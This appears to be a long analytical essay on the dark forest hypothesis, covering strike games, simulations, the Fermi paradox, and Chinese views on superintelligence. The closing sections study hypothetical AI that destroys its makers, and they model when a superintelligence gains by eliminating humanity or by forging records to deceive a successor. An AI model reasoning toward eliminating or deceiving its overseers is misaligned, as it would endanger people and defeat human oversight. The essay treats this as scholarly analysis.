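This calculation leaves out the risk of not attacking. A civilization that thought its neighbor 40 percent likely to destroy it would accept an 18.5 percent risk instead. Korhonen also assumes the four probabilities rather than estimating them, and multiplying them treats the failures as independent. If one blunder would cause all four failures, a 95 percent chance of avoiding each would leave a total risk of only 5 percent.

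The argument about distance is stronger, because an attack is risky whether civilizations are far apart or close together. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart. If one attacked after noticing a neighbor's signals, its information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the target would have had centuries to settle places the attacker didn't know about. Even a few survivors would be a problem. Five thousand people whose numbers grow by 1 percent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen says a little over 700, which is too low), a short reprieve for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. If civilizations are much closer together, the target has less time to prepare, but more of them could witness the attack.

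Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are relatives, such as colonies of the victim or of the attacker. A colony of the attacker has reasons to turn on it, because a government that exterminates aliens may not spare its own species, and anyone who retaliates may not distinguish between the guilty world and its colonies. The victim may also be a decoy. An advanced civilization that worried about hostile neighbors could imitate the signals of a primitive one and wait to see who attacked.

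*The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), a short paper by Chao Yu that Dam quotes, accepts Liu's picture of the universe as a dark forest but gives different advice. No attacker can be sure that a more advanced civilization won't notice the attack, and if a hunter shoots the child, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter." Yu therefore advises civilizations to stay concealed, reduce contact with the outside, and avoid attacking or even observing others. Yu relies on Luo Ji's own premise, because a civilization that should fear unknown hunters enough to stay silent should also fear them enough not to attack.

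### What a near neighbor would imply

Korhonen and Yu assume that other civilizations may be watching. Jebari and Asker argue that finding one neighbor would be evidence that there are others. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to hold 10 civilizations or 100,000, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being close enough for us to notice. The chance of finding a neighbor would be about 0.01 percent with 10 civilizations and 63 percent with 100,000. Finding one would therefore make the crowded galaxy more than 6,000 times as likely as the emptier one.

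They then argue that if many civilizations have survived near each other, some mechanism must be keeping them from attacking, and it would probably protect us too. In that case, they write, "we need not resort to a pre-emptive attack." They return to the two-player game from Jebari's earlier paper with Olsson-Yaouzis, in which attacking was risk-dominant, and point out that neither side attacks if each assumes the other is unlikely to.

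Jebari and Asker leave open why the neighbors have survived, and the argument depends on the reason. If the neighbors hold back because they fear punishment, or because weapons rarely work over such distances, we are probably safe as well. If they have survived only by hiding, their survival is no evidence of what happens to a civilization after it is found. How we found a neighbor would be a clue to which explanation is right. A civilization that had broadcast for ten thousand years without coming to harm would be good evidence of restraint, much better than one we had glimpsed despite its efforts to hide.

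### Who would fire?

Fear of punishment restrains an attacker only if some witness is willing to punish it, and a witness that strikes may reveal itself too. Korhonen answers that striking a proven aggressor carries a different kind of risk from striking a stranger, because the aggressor has already shown what it is willing and able to do. But *First They Came for the Others* (2026), by Che, Huang and Lim, models one attacker and two potential victims and finds, in Dam's summary, that the attacker can pick them off one at a time if the bystander thinks it is unlikely enough to be next. Making attacks harder can even help the attacker, presumably because a bystander then expects fewer of them.

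Navarro and Pereau study the related question of who destroys a planet once its position is known. In their "world-killer" game, as Dam describes it, several civilizations have discovered a planet, and each decides whether to launch an anonymous attack without knowing what the others will do. This is a volunteer's dilemma, because every civilization wants the planet destroyed but would rather another did it.

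Suppose each of *N* civilizations gains *v* if the planet dies and loses *c* by launching, where *c* is less than *v*. Launching brings *v* − *c* for certain. Holding back brings *v* if another civilization launches and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each is indifferent between the two, so the chance that none of the others launches must equal *c*/*v*. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, two civilizations each launch 90 percent of the time, and the planet is 99 percent likely to be attacked. With ten civilizations, each launches 23 percent of the time, and the chance of an attack is 92 percent. With a hundred, each launches only 2 percent of the time, but the chance of an attack is still 90 percent.

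As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one launches approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is what a civilization loses by launching and *v* is what it gains. Navarro and Pereau's conclusion that "a world-killer will always emerge" is therefore too strong. If *c* is 80 percent of *v*, a large crowd leaves the planet alone about four times out of five. Because the attack is anonymous, *c* includes no danger to the attacker. If launching might expose the attacker, *c* rises, and once it exceeds *v* nobody launches. Punishing an aggressor is also a volunteer's dilemma, so Korhonen's witnesses may each wait for another to act.

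Other games in the same paper assume that a third party will destroy any civilization that is revealed. In the survival game, two civilizations know about each other and know that others may exist, and whichever reveals itself is destroyed. Staying hidden is the better choice whatever the other civilization does. In the deterrence game, revealing both planets' positions destroys both. Neither game models whether the third party would benefit from attacking, which is the point that Korhonen and Yu dispute.

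### An open list of players

Dam examines how much of the two-player analysis still holds when nobody knows who else is there. No agent knows whether its list of the others is complete, which Dam calls an open roster. Strangers may be near, may see what an agent does, and may respond by attacking or helping, after a delay that depends on distance. Ten of the sixteen treatments in Dam's comparison assume a known set of players.

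In Dam's model, an agent has located a neighbor and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. It wants to survive for as long as possible. Time runs in steps, a first step and then *n* later ones, and the value of each course is the expected number of steps at whose start the agent still exists. Suppose that one course is better as long as no stranger acts, where acting means attacking the agent, helping it, or striking the neighbor. Dam proves that this course stays better, whatever else the agent believes, exactly when the probability that a stranger acts is no higher than

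*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the advantage of the better course, in expected steps, when no stranger acts; *a* is the agent's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it; and *n* is the number of later steps, which must be at least two. The result applies when the agent has not observed that either course would itself be fatal.

The term *a*(*n* − 1) is the limit on how far strangers can put the second course ahead of the first. Nobody attacks the agent in the first step, and an attack in the second takes effect only in the third, so every course gives the agent more than 1 + *a* steps. With the best possible help, a course gives close to 1 + *a* + *a*(*n* − 1). Strangers who attack the agent if it takes the first course and protect it if it takes the second can therefore put the second ahead by almost *a*(*n* − 1). If strangers act with probability *w*, the first course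 is sure to keep its lead as long as (1 − *w*)*m* is at least *wa*(*n* − 1). Solving for *w* gives the threshold.

The threshold is always below one half. Because *m* is also a difference between two courses within the same range, it must be smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), and a number divided by the sum of itself and a larger number is less than one half.

In Dam's main example, the neighbor is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. The agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet step. The neighbor's attacks succeed 99 percent of the time and the agent's strikes 90 percent of the time. Over two later steps, striking gives 2.63 expected steps out of three and doing neither gives 1.91, so *m* is 0.72.

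| Later steps (*n*) | Advantage of striking (*m*) | *a*(*n* − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if strangers never help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

A civilization has about as strong a reason as possible to strike first when its neighbor is certain to attack. Even then, the strike is not justified if there is a 50 percent chance that another civilization that may be watching will act. Over two hundred steps, even a 4 percent chance is too high to justify the strike.

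The threshold falls steeply over long periods because of possible help, as the last column shows. Without help, ordinary dangers would probably kill the agent within a few dozen steps, which limits how much it can gain from any course of action. A stranger who could make the agent almost certain to survive every step could be worth nearly two hundred steps, and even a small chance of losing such a protector outweighs the benefit of removing one aggressor. If help could raise the chance of surviving a step to only 95 percent, Dam's formula would give a threshold of about 0.30 over two hundred steps. The last column, where the threshold hardly changes, is therefore more relevant for readers who find benevolent protectors far-fetched.

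The threshold also depends on distance. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the round trip to the nearest stranger takes five steps instead of one, since strangers then have less time to respond. But an agent can only assume that nobody is closer, because it may have missed someone.

A probability above the threshold means that some belief about the strangers favors another course, not that striking is wrong. That belief may be extreme, such as that the strangers will almost certainly kill a civilization that strikes and almost certainly protect one that holds back. A civilization that believes strangers rarely notice anything, for instance, can still conclude that it should strike. Dam rules out settling the question from facts about the two parties alone, as Luo Ji does.

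### When a strike drives off a stronger enemy

Dam's result does not settle whether to strike or show restraint. It limits both cases in the same way, and in one of Dam's examples, a strike that attracts attention can make the striker safer.

In this example the neighbor is harmless, but two hostile strangers are nearby, one strong and one weak. Each can attack only once. The strong one already knows where the agent is, and its attack has a 99 percent chance of success. The weak one's attack has only a 10 percent chance, and it will discover the agent only if the agent strikes.

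If the agent does nothing, the strong stranger values attacking it at 0.891 and attacking its best alternative target at 0.847, so it attacks the agent. If the agent strikes the neighbor, the weak stranger notices and attacks the agent first. Because the agent may then already be dead, the value to the strong stranger of attacking it falls to 0.803, and the strong stranger chooses another target. Over seven steps, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 1.97 steps if it does nothing and 4.87 if it strikes.

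The strike attracts a weak enemy, which keeps a strong one away, without removing a threat or frightening anyone. Dam calls this displacement and compares it to predators that get in each other's way, to the benefit of their prey. The example works only for particular numbers, and nobody would plan a strike around strangers it has never seen. But it shows that Korhonen and Yu make a further assumption about who is watching when they treat exposure as purely a danger.

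### What happens in simulations

Simulations set particular rules for what strangers may do. The simplest, by Kuusela and Roy, has two civilizations and no witnesses. Each civilization's technology grows along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and shoot. Each knows where the other is, attacks land instantly, and the stronger side always destroys the weaker. Being destroyed counts as a loss of 1, and Kuusela and Roy varied the moral penalty for attacking.

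When attacking carried no penalty, a strong civilization always attacked a weaker one that might overtake it. When the penalty was 0.1, the result depended on what the strong civilization assumed about the weak one. If it assumed that the weak one acted at random, it attacked more often the more certain it was of being overtaken. If it assumed that the weak one was rational and had the same scruples, it never attacked, because the weak one would have no reason to attack after overtaking it. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the weak one had no scruples, it sometimes attacked.

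Despite the paper's title, *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, thinking about the other side's reasoning stopped the attacks in this comparison. Doubt about the other side's morals brought some of them back, but the evidence for this is thin. The strong civilization attacked in at most 23 percent of trials, with a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points.

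Ou built two simulations that include witnesses and ran each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps. In the first, strategies evolve by natural selection. One hundred civilizations sit at random positions, and each inherits two traits: whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes what it finds. A tenth are hostile and strike regardless. Signals and strikes travel at the speed of light, and strikes succeed 70 percent of the time. As in Ou's two-player model, the target of a failed strike hits back, but here any strike may expose the striker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, with occasional mutations. Survivors with more peaceful contacts leave more copies.

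Silence spread in every run, as broadcasters fell from 70 percent of civilizations to 5 percent or less. But striking also fell, to 2 percent or less, even though it is risk-dominant at these settings in the two-player theory. Striking persisted only when Ou made 30 percent of civilizations hostile, raised strike success to 95 percent and made strikes invisible to others. Even then, strikers were a majority of the non-hostile civilizations in only four of the twelve runs. When there were no hostile civilizations and enough to gain from contact, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

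In Ou's second simulation, civilizations reason about whether to hide and whether to strike. They start small and grow by using resources they share with neighbors, and occasionally one becomes five times as capable in a single jump. Larger civilizations are easier to find, and a strike is more likely to succeed if the attacker is stronger relative to its target. A new civilization first believes that almost nobody strikes. It revises this belief as it watches what happens to others, then uses Ou's formulas to make both decisions.

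Here too most civilizations learned to hide. Among those that had lived for at least 100 steps, a median of 10 percent still broadcast. If Ou prevented them from learning, they all broadcast. But this time non-hostile civilizations did strike, and their choices depended on the size of the target:

| Target | Share struck by non-hostile civilizations that found it |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
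| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Luo Ji's hunter shoots whatever he meets, but the civilizations in Ou's model attack weaker ones and leave their equals alone. A median of only 13 percent of new civilizations survived for 100 steps, and most of the rest died before finding anyone. Civilizations did not have to be hostile to attack. Non-hostile ones struck a median of 36 percent of those they found, and 37 percent when Ou removed the hostile ones. When Ou gave every civilization the same fixed strength, no non-hostile civilization struck first, and 87 percent of newcomers survived.

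Adapting the two-player threshold to unequal sides helps to explain the pattern. If the strong side's strike succeeds with probability *q*<sub>S</sub> and the weak side's reply with probability *q*<sub>W</sub>, the strong side should strike when

*r* > 1 − *q*<sub>S</sub> + *K*/(*q*<sub>W</sub>*M*)

where *r* is again the chance that the other side strikes, *K* the cost of launching and *M* the loss from extinction. Suppose that *q*<sub>S</sub> is 99 percent and *q*<sub>W</sub> is 10 percent. With Ou's launch cost, one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction, a 1.5 percent chance of attack is enough to justify striking. If launching costs a twentieth of that loss, the chance has to exceed 51 percent. In Ou's simulation the same increase in cost reduced first strikes from 36 percent of finds to 1 percent. Ou chose the lower cost without any evidence about real interstellar weapons, so the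 simulation shows that cheap strikes endanger the weak but gives no reason to think that strikes are cheap.

Kwan Hong Tan's *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* (September 2026), which Dam describes, simulates civilizations that enter and leave a bounded galaxy. In the simulation, attacks make nearby observers more hostile, so violence can spread beyond the two civilizations first involved. Tan concludes that the dark forest is "a conditional, endogenous phase rather than a universal equilibrium", meaning that a population can enter it under some conditions and not others.

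The simulations reach different results about striking mainly because they put the striker in different positions. In Ou's selection model, the target has usually not found the striker, so leaving it alone carries little risk, while a failed strike reveals the striker. The two-player theory assumes that both sides have already found each other, which makes waiting much more dangerous. In Ou's second model, a strong civilization can remove a possible future rival with little fear of retaliation, and Kuusela and Roy remove even that fear by making the stronger side's victory certain. Their results are closer to Ou's than they look, because their civilizations held back when the moral cost was a tenth of the loss from destruction, and half that cost was enough to stop nearly all first strikes in Ou's model.

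Witnesses account for another part of the difference. When Ou gave every strike a 60 percent chance of exposing the striker to others, the share of finds that led to a first strike in the second model fell from 36 to 14 percent. Kuusela and Roy's model has no witnesses, and attackers in Tan's model consider only retaliation by their target, so witnesses cannot deter them, however many there are.

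## Does the argument explain why we have found no aliens?

To resolve the Fermi paradox, the dark forest argument has to show that nearly every civilization starts hiding before anyone can detect it. The formal models don't show this. In Ou's simulations, most but not all civilizations learned to hide. Humanity, the only real civilization we can observe, had been sending out radio signals for about a century when Liu's novel appeared.

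### Why 99 percent is not enough

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object to every explanation that depends on all aliens behaving the same way. The mechanism behind such behavior "must be extremely reliable", because a few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky with signals. If 10,000 civilizations were close enough for us to notice and 99 percent of them hid, we could still find 100. To give us even a 50 percent chance of finding none, each civilization's chance of failing to hide could be no more than about 1 in 14,000. Sandberg and colleagues add that nobody knows enough about motives and societies on Earth to make claims this strong about other planets.

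"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that the silence needs no special mechanism. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars that have planets, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor, which is misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and would almost never be empty. But if each factor is drawn at random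 from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values bring the whole product close to zero.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges to match what scientists know. By far the widest is for the rate at which life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations in a galaxy like ours came out at 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before anyone looks at the sky, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is already 52 percent. How much looking adds depends on what is missing:

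| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

Liu's argument is best at explaining radio silence, which needs the least explanation because it barely changes the estimate. The absence of alien settlers matters much more. Most studies find that a civilization could settle the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. To explain that absence, fear would have to stop civilizations from spreading as well as from communicating, yet under Luo Ji's own growth axiom they expand continuously.

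The weak point in this calculation is the origin of life. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, note that life appeared on Earth more than 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after there was water, which may mean that life starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues give this little weight, because observers can only exist on a planet where life began, and perhaps only where it began early enough for intelligence to follow.

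"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" makes the dark forest unnecessary as an explanation but doesn't rule it out. The paper allows that civilizations might go unseen for some systematic reason, and fear of hunters would be one. If there is a one in ten chance of such a reason, the absence of alien settlers raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 percent to roughly 91 percent, instead of the 99.6 percent it would reach otherwise. For someone certain that every civilization hides, the chance stays at 52 percent. That person can't treat the silence as evidence for the dark forest, because they would expect the same silence from an empty galaxy.

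### What a quiet civilization still shows

Noah Smith objects in an essay on Noahpinion that space is transparent. A hunter can build telescopes or send probes without waiting for a message. Smith roughly calculates that seeing details a centimeter across on a planet ten light years away would take a telescope array as wide as Saturn's orbit, but finding a civilization would take much less. We may one day use the Sun's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on the planets of other stars.

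A planet's air can also show signs of life long before anyone there builds a transmitter. Oxygen, which astronomers look for as one such sign, began to build up in Earth's air about 2.4 billion years ago and approached its present level about 400 million years ago, according to Wilman and colleagues. Even since the later date, light from Earth has had time to cross the galaxy about 4,000 times. Our radio signals are recent and faint by comparison. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that an observer could detect our ordinary emissions from about 60 light years away, and a deliberate message like the one sent from the Arecibo telescope from between 100 and 4,800 light years away.

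An old civilization would also have had time to come and look. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Hunters following Luo Ji's rule, under which even an infant is a threat, could have sterilized Earth before people existed. Our survival is weaker evidence against such hunters than it seems, since we could only be here to consider the question if Earth had been spared. But if hunters killed at the first sign of life, hardly any civilizations would be left to hide.

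Smith also asks who does the killing. If the most advanced civilizations can see us, they can destroy us, but they haven't. If they are too afraid to build anything conspicuous, including powerful ships, it's hard to see how they could exterminate anyone.

### Can the hunters enforce silence?

One reply is that the argument doesn't require every attacker to act from fear or every hidden civilization to have chosen wisely. In a 2005 paper discussed in Overcoming Bias' *On Berserkers*, Adrian Kent proposed that evolution has suppressed "cosmic conspicuity", since conspicuous civilizations die and those that remain are hard to see. This answers the reliability objection better than a shared motive does, because attackers remove the exceptions. It also requires no agreement among the attackers, whereas the zoo hypothesis requires advanced civilizations to agree to leave us undisturbed. *Spatio-temporal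 Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) finds that distance would break a common culture of that kind into several separate ones. But *On Berserkers* criticizes Kent for never showing that any particular version of the scenario holds together, and Kent concedes that the outcome "surely depends on many unknowns".

Hunters also need time to destroy a civilization. Suppose one detectable civilization appears in the galaxy every hundred years, and the nearest hunter is 1,000 light years away. The signals take 1,000 years to reach the hunter and the weapon takes at least as long to arrive, so each civilization is detectable for at least 2,000 years, and there would be about twenty to find at any time. We could easily have missed twenty if their signals are as weak as ours, but then distance and weak signals help explain the silence, along with hunters.

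The strikes might be visible, as the one on Luo Ji's star is in the novel. But at the same rate, our galaxy would have only about one strike a century, and astronomers have had good instruments for less time than that. Strikes that destroy stars should also be visible in other galaxies, though we might mistake them for natural explosions.

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, offer a motive for hiding based on physics. They imagine a civilization living on ships that travel close to the speed of light. At top speed, one year on board corresponds to 10,000 years outside. The travelers could cover 20,000 light years in 20 years of their own time, but they would be very easy to kill. Hitting a 100-kilogram object at top speed would release about as much energy as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The ship could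 hardly swerve to avoid the object, since it can move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers in a year of outside time.

These travelers would also have little warning of new enemies. On a ship approaching Earth at that speed, human history from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes would go by in about a year. This supports the idea of a technological explosion better than Luo Ji's reasoning does, because even steady progress on a planet would look like an explosion from the ship. An attacker would have to know the ship's course in advance, so the travelers could protect themselves by keeping it secret or changing it unpredictably.

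Civilizations would acquire this motive too late for it to explain the silence, however. Accelerating one large ship takes about 10<sup>22</sup> watts, roughly a billion times the power humanity uses, and Reiss and Feng consider civilizations that control the entire output of a star. They estimate that humanity would need about 3,000 years to control that much power if its use grew by 1 percent a year. Such a civilization would probably have been conspicuous for centuries before it had ships to protect. Slow clocks could also explain a lack of visitors, even if no civilization feared another. If the travelers sent an expedition to Earth every year by their own time, one would arrive every 10,000 years by ours.

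### Killer probes and early extinction

Hunters could leave the killing to machines like Brin's deadly probes. This version of Liu's threat meets the reliability objection more easily, since a single release is enough. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats the spread of such a threat as an epidemic among galaxies. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of becoming infected spontaneously, and the infection also spreads outward at a fixed speed. An infected galaxy becomes permanently uninhabitable but may show no sign that we could see. Any living observers must therefore be somewhere the infection hasn't reached.

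Probes like these could threaten a civilization without any chain of suspicion, and silence would not protect it if they visited every star. The probes might also threaten each other. The Cosmos article *Are self-replicating extraterrestrial spy probes eating each other?* describes a model by Duncan Forgan in which some probes prey on others, but the model's numbers are guesses that probably can't be checked.

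Another proposed explanation is that AI destroys civilizations early. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposed that AI is the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Garrett argued that civilizations develop superintelligence before they have lasting settlements on other planets. While everyone still lives on one planet, a war accelerated by AI could kill them all, or a superintelligence could do so deliberately, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett estimated that a detectable civilization lasts 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, one civilization appears in the galaxy per century, so only one or two would exist at a time.

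The reliability objection applies here too, because the number of civilizations depends on their average lifetime. If one in a hundred survived its AI and lasted a million years, the average would rise to about 10,000 years and the galaxy would have about 100 civilizations.

### Where are the machines?

A superintelligence that killed its makers might still be around for us to find. *The Dark Planet: Why the Fermi Paradox Survives Critique* credits Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others with the objection that if AI regularly ended civilizations, we should see a galaxy full of its constructions. Garrett acknowledges that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through space, but treats the lack of visible galactic civilizations as further evidence of a filter. This reasoning works only if the AI also dies or stays where it is.

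Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI need not be expansionist, since natural selection didn't produce it. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the earth scientist Craig Walton replies that an AI aggressive enough to wipe out its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expanding afterwards. He argues that either such events also destroy the AI or we are the first in the galaxy to get this far, and he considers the latter more plausible.

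The astronomer Sergey Popov has since proposed that AI would make civilizations too rational to expand, because the desire to settle the galaxy comes mostly from prestige and romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts this about empires but not about backups. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* the value of surviving it, and *c* the cost of sending copies elsewhere. Backups are worth having when

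*pV* > *c*

and automation makes *c* very small. Sending a ten-kilogram probe off at 1 percent of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station generates in half a day. Even if most AIs declined, a single one that accepted could seed a large region within a few million years.

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* points out that an AI which eradicates its makers must also choose to keep a small footprint if it is to explain why we see no aliens, and treats these as two separate demands on the AI's values. Liu's reasoning could connect them through fear, since an AI that killed its makers to protect itself might hide from other AIs for the same reason. But nearly all such AIs would have to decide to hide, and fear is also a reason to spread, because an AI that expects someone to destroy its home star has more need of a backup elsewhere than one that feels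 safe.

### What silence can tell us about superintelligences

The lack of visible constructions is evidence against old, conspicuous superintelligences nearby, but much weaker evidence against quiet ones. Ivliev expects any backups to be small, use little power and communicate rarely. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System has not been searched for probes.

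The silence is even weaker evidence of how superintelligences would treat one another. Two at peace might be as quiet as two hiding from each other in fear, and if so, our failure to detect either pair doesn't change the relative odds of peace and fear. Wilman and colleagues call it "a more speculative matter" whether a superintelligence would threaten others that arose independently on different planets. Walton argues that even copies of a single AI might come to compete, because the speed of light would prevent an expanding AI from keeping its distant copies identical, and they would evolve apart.

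Better evidence would have to come from a superintelligence that others could also have found. If one had been easy to detect for a million years without coming to harm, either its neighbors had left it alone or it had no neighbors. If astronomers found the remains of several that had died soon after becoming easy to detect, and could tell that they had not destroyed themselves, that would support Liu.

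## How have Chinese writers applied it to superintelligence?

Chinese writers on superintelligence seldom use the dark forest argument. Zhang Xiaoyu, who discusses it most fully, argues in an August 2025 piece for the Tencent Research Institute that the chain of suspicion does not apply to AI. He also gives a reason why a superintelligence might spare humanity even if nobody could force it to. Liu's own 2026 remarks about AI are mostly affectionate. Two other writers draw on the Trisolarans' transparent minds rather than the dark forest argument, and philosophers who write about conflict between people and machines mostly don't use Liu's work at all.

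### Is AI an alien?

Zhang Xiaoyu objects that a superintelligence would not be a stranger to us, as Luo Ji's civilizations are to one another, because AI learns from what people have written about their fears, loyalties and quarrels. It can also talk to people without waiting a century for a reply. Luo Ji gives shared culture and quick communication as reasons the chain of suspicion is short on Earth, and both would apply between people and AI.

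Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, supports part of this in *在碳硅纪元重新定义“生而为人”*, an interview by Wang and Yang (2026). Guo calls a large language model a bookworm that grows up in reverse, because a baby gets to know the world before learning to talk, while a model builds its picture of the world from language. Guo thinks people and models may now reason alike as far as language goes. But human thought also depends on a body, emotions and relationships, which language models lack, so the likeness covers only part of what makes people predictable to each other.

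Learning from people is also different from thinking like them. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes an essay on "alien minds" that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in September 2026. In Guancha's account, Pachocki writes that modern AI grows out of enormous amounts of computation instead of following a blueprint, that its intelligence arises very differently from the human brain's, and that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align it. Pachocki is writing about how the mind forms and Zhang Xiaoyu about what it learns from, so both could be right. A model could learn human culture thoroughly and still reach decisions in ways nobody can follow.

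Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, starts from almost the same premise as Zhang Xiaoyu but reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. Tang (2026), in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, describes AI as a mirror image of human intelligence that may think further and more thoroughly than we do. Tang argues that because deception, plunder, hatred and war persist among humans, they are bound to carry over into AI's thinking. (The texts AI learns from presumably include *The Dark Forest*.) Tang expects relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another better.

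The battle between the five human warships in the novel fits Tang's view better than Zhang Xiaoyu's. Two sides can know each other well and still be unsure of each other's intentions when both have a motive to hide them. Familiarity between people and AI is also mostly one-way, because AI is trained on what people write, while people can't determine an AI's aims by inspecting its parameters. How far people can verify those aims by other means is a technical question that shared culture doesn't answer.

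### The civilization contract

Even an AI that understood people perfectly might have no use for them. Zhang Xiaoyu's answer is what he calls a civilization contract: a first superintelligence spares humanity so that its own, stronger successor has reason to spare it. Spelled out, the argument needs five steps:

1. The first superintelligence is so strong that people can neither resist nor punish it.
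2. It will not stay the strongest. One day a successor will stand to it as it stands to us.
3. The successor will be able to find out how it treated its makers.
4. If it destroyed them, it has set a precedent for destroying whoever came before. If it spared them, the precedent favors mercy.
5. It therefore spares humanity for its own sake.

Nobody signs the contract that Zhang Xiaoyu describes, and its enforcer does not exist yet. Chao Yu similarly advises hunters to hold their fire in case someone stronger is watching, but his watcher is elsewhere in space, while Zhang's is in the future.

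A simple model shows what the contract depends on. Let *s* be the chance that a stronger successor appears. Let *a* be the chance that it spares a superintelligence that spared humanity, and *b* the chance that it spares one that didn't. Let *c* be the cost of leaving people alone, as a fraction of the value that the first superintelligence places on its own survival. Sparing humanity pays when

*s*(*a* − *b*) > *c*

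Suppose a successor is 50 percent likely to appear, and it spares those who kept the contract 60 percent of the time and those who broke it 50 percent of the time. Keeping the contract is then worth 5 percent of the value of survival. If leaving people alone reduces that value by 2 percent, the superintelligence should leave them alone, even though a good record improves its odds only slightly. But if the successor doesn't care about precedent, the two chances of being spared are equal and keeping the contract is worth nothing.

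A selfish successor would care about precedent only if its own successor will judge it. Suppose each superintelligence asks only whether its predecessor spared its own maker. The second should then spare the first whatever the first did to humanity, because destroying it would give the third a reason to destroy the second. The first would therefore gain nothing by sparing humanity. To avoid this, the contract needs a rule that destroying a predecessor that broke the contract doesn't count as a breach, and every superintelligence would have to expect all later ones to apply that rule. There is also an equilibrium in which each superintelligence expects its successor to destroy it regardless, so none has a reason to spare its maker.

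The record could also be false. A superintelligence that had destroyed humanity could claim that people had killed each other, and it would control nearly all the evidence. If a forgery fools its successor 70 percent of the time, its chance of mercy after breaking the contract rises from 50 to 57 percent. Keeping the contract is then worth only 1.5 percent, less than what the superintelligence gives up by keeping it. Living people would be the hardest evidence to fake, but a superintelligence could keep a few thousand of them in a reserve to show its successor. Zhang Xiaoyu's bargain needs some standard for how many people the superintelligence must spare and how well it must treat them.

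If no successor is coming, nobody enforces the contract. In the original example, sparing people is worthwhile as long as a successor is more than 20 percent likely. Knowing that the line will end would be worse than ordinary doubt about a successor. The last superintelligence would have no reason to reward its predecessor's good record, so its predecessor, foreseeing this, would have no reason to build one, and so on back to the first. Pensions that each generation pays to its parents have the same weakness, since workers who knew that no younger generation would follow would have no selfish reason to contribute. The contract works best if every superintelligence thinks that a stronger one may still come, which would be hard to believe if intelligence has a physical limit and one of them has nearly reached it.

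The hardest problem for the contract is that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, so destroying them might prevent a successor from ever appearing. This is the same as Luo Ji's argument for a preventive strike. In the example, a superintelligence that spares people has a 20 percent risk of being destroyed by a successor, and the other drawbacks of sparing them raise its expected loss to 22 percent. Destroying them brings an expected loss of 25 percent if a successor remains just as likely, but it becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of a successor from 50 percent to below 44 percent. If the superintelligence puts survival above every other consideration, that threshold falls only to 40 percent.

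The first superintelligence might instead build the successor itself. It could then try to make the successor friendly to it, or decline to build one it couldn't trust. It would face the same problem that people face with the AI they build, and might prefer to solve it technically rather than rely on a reputation for mercy.

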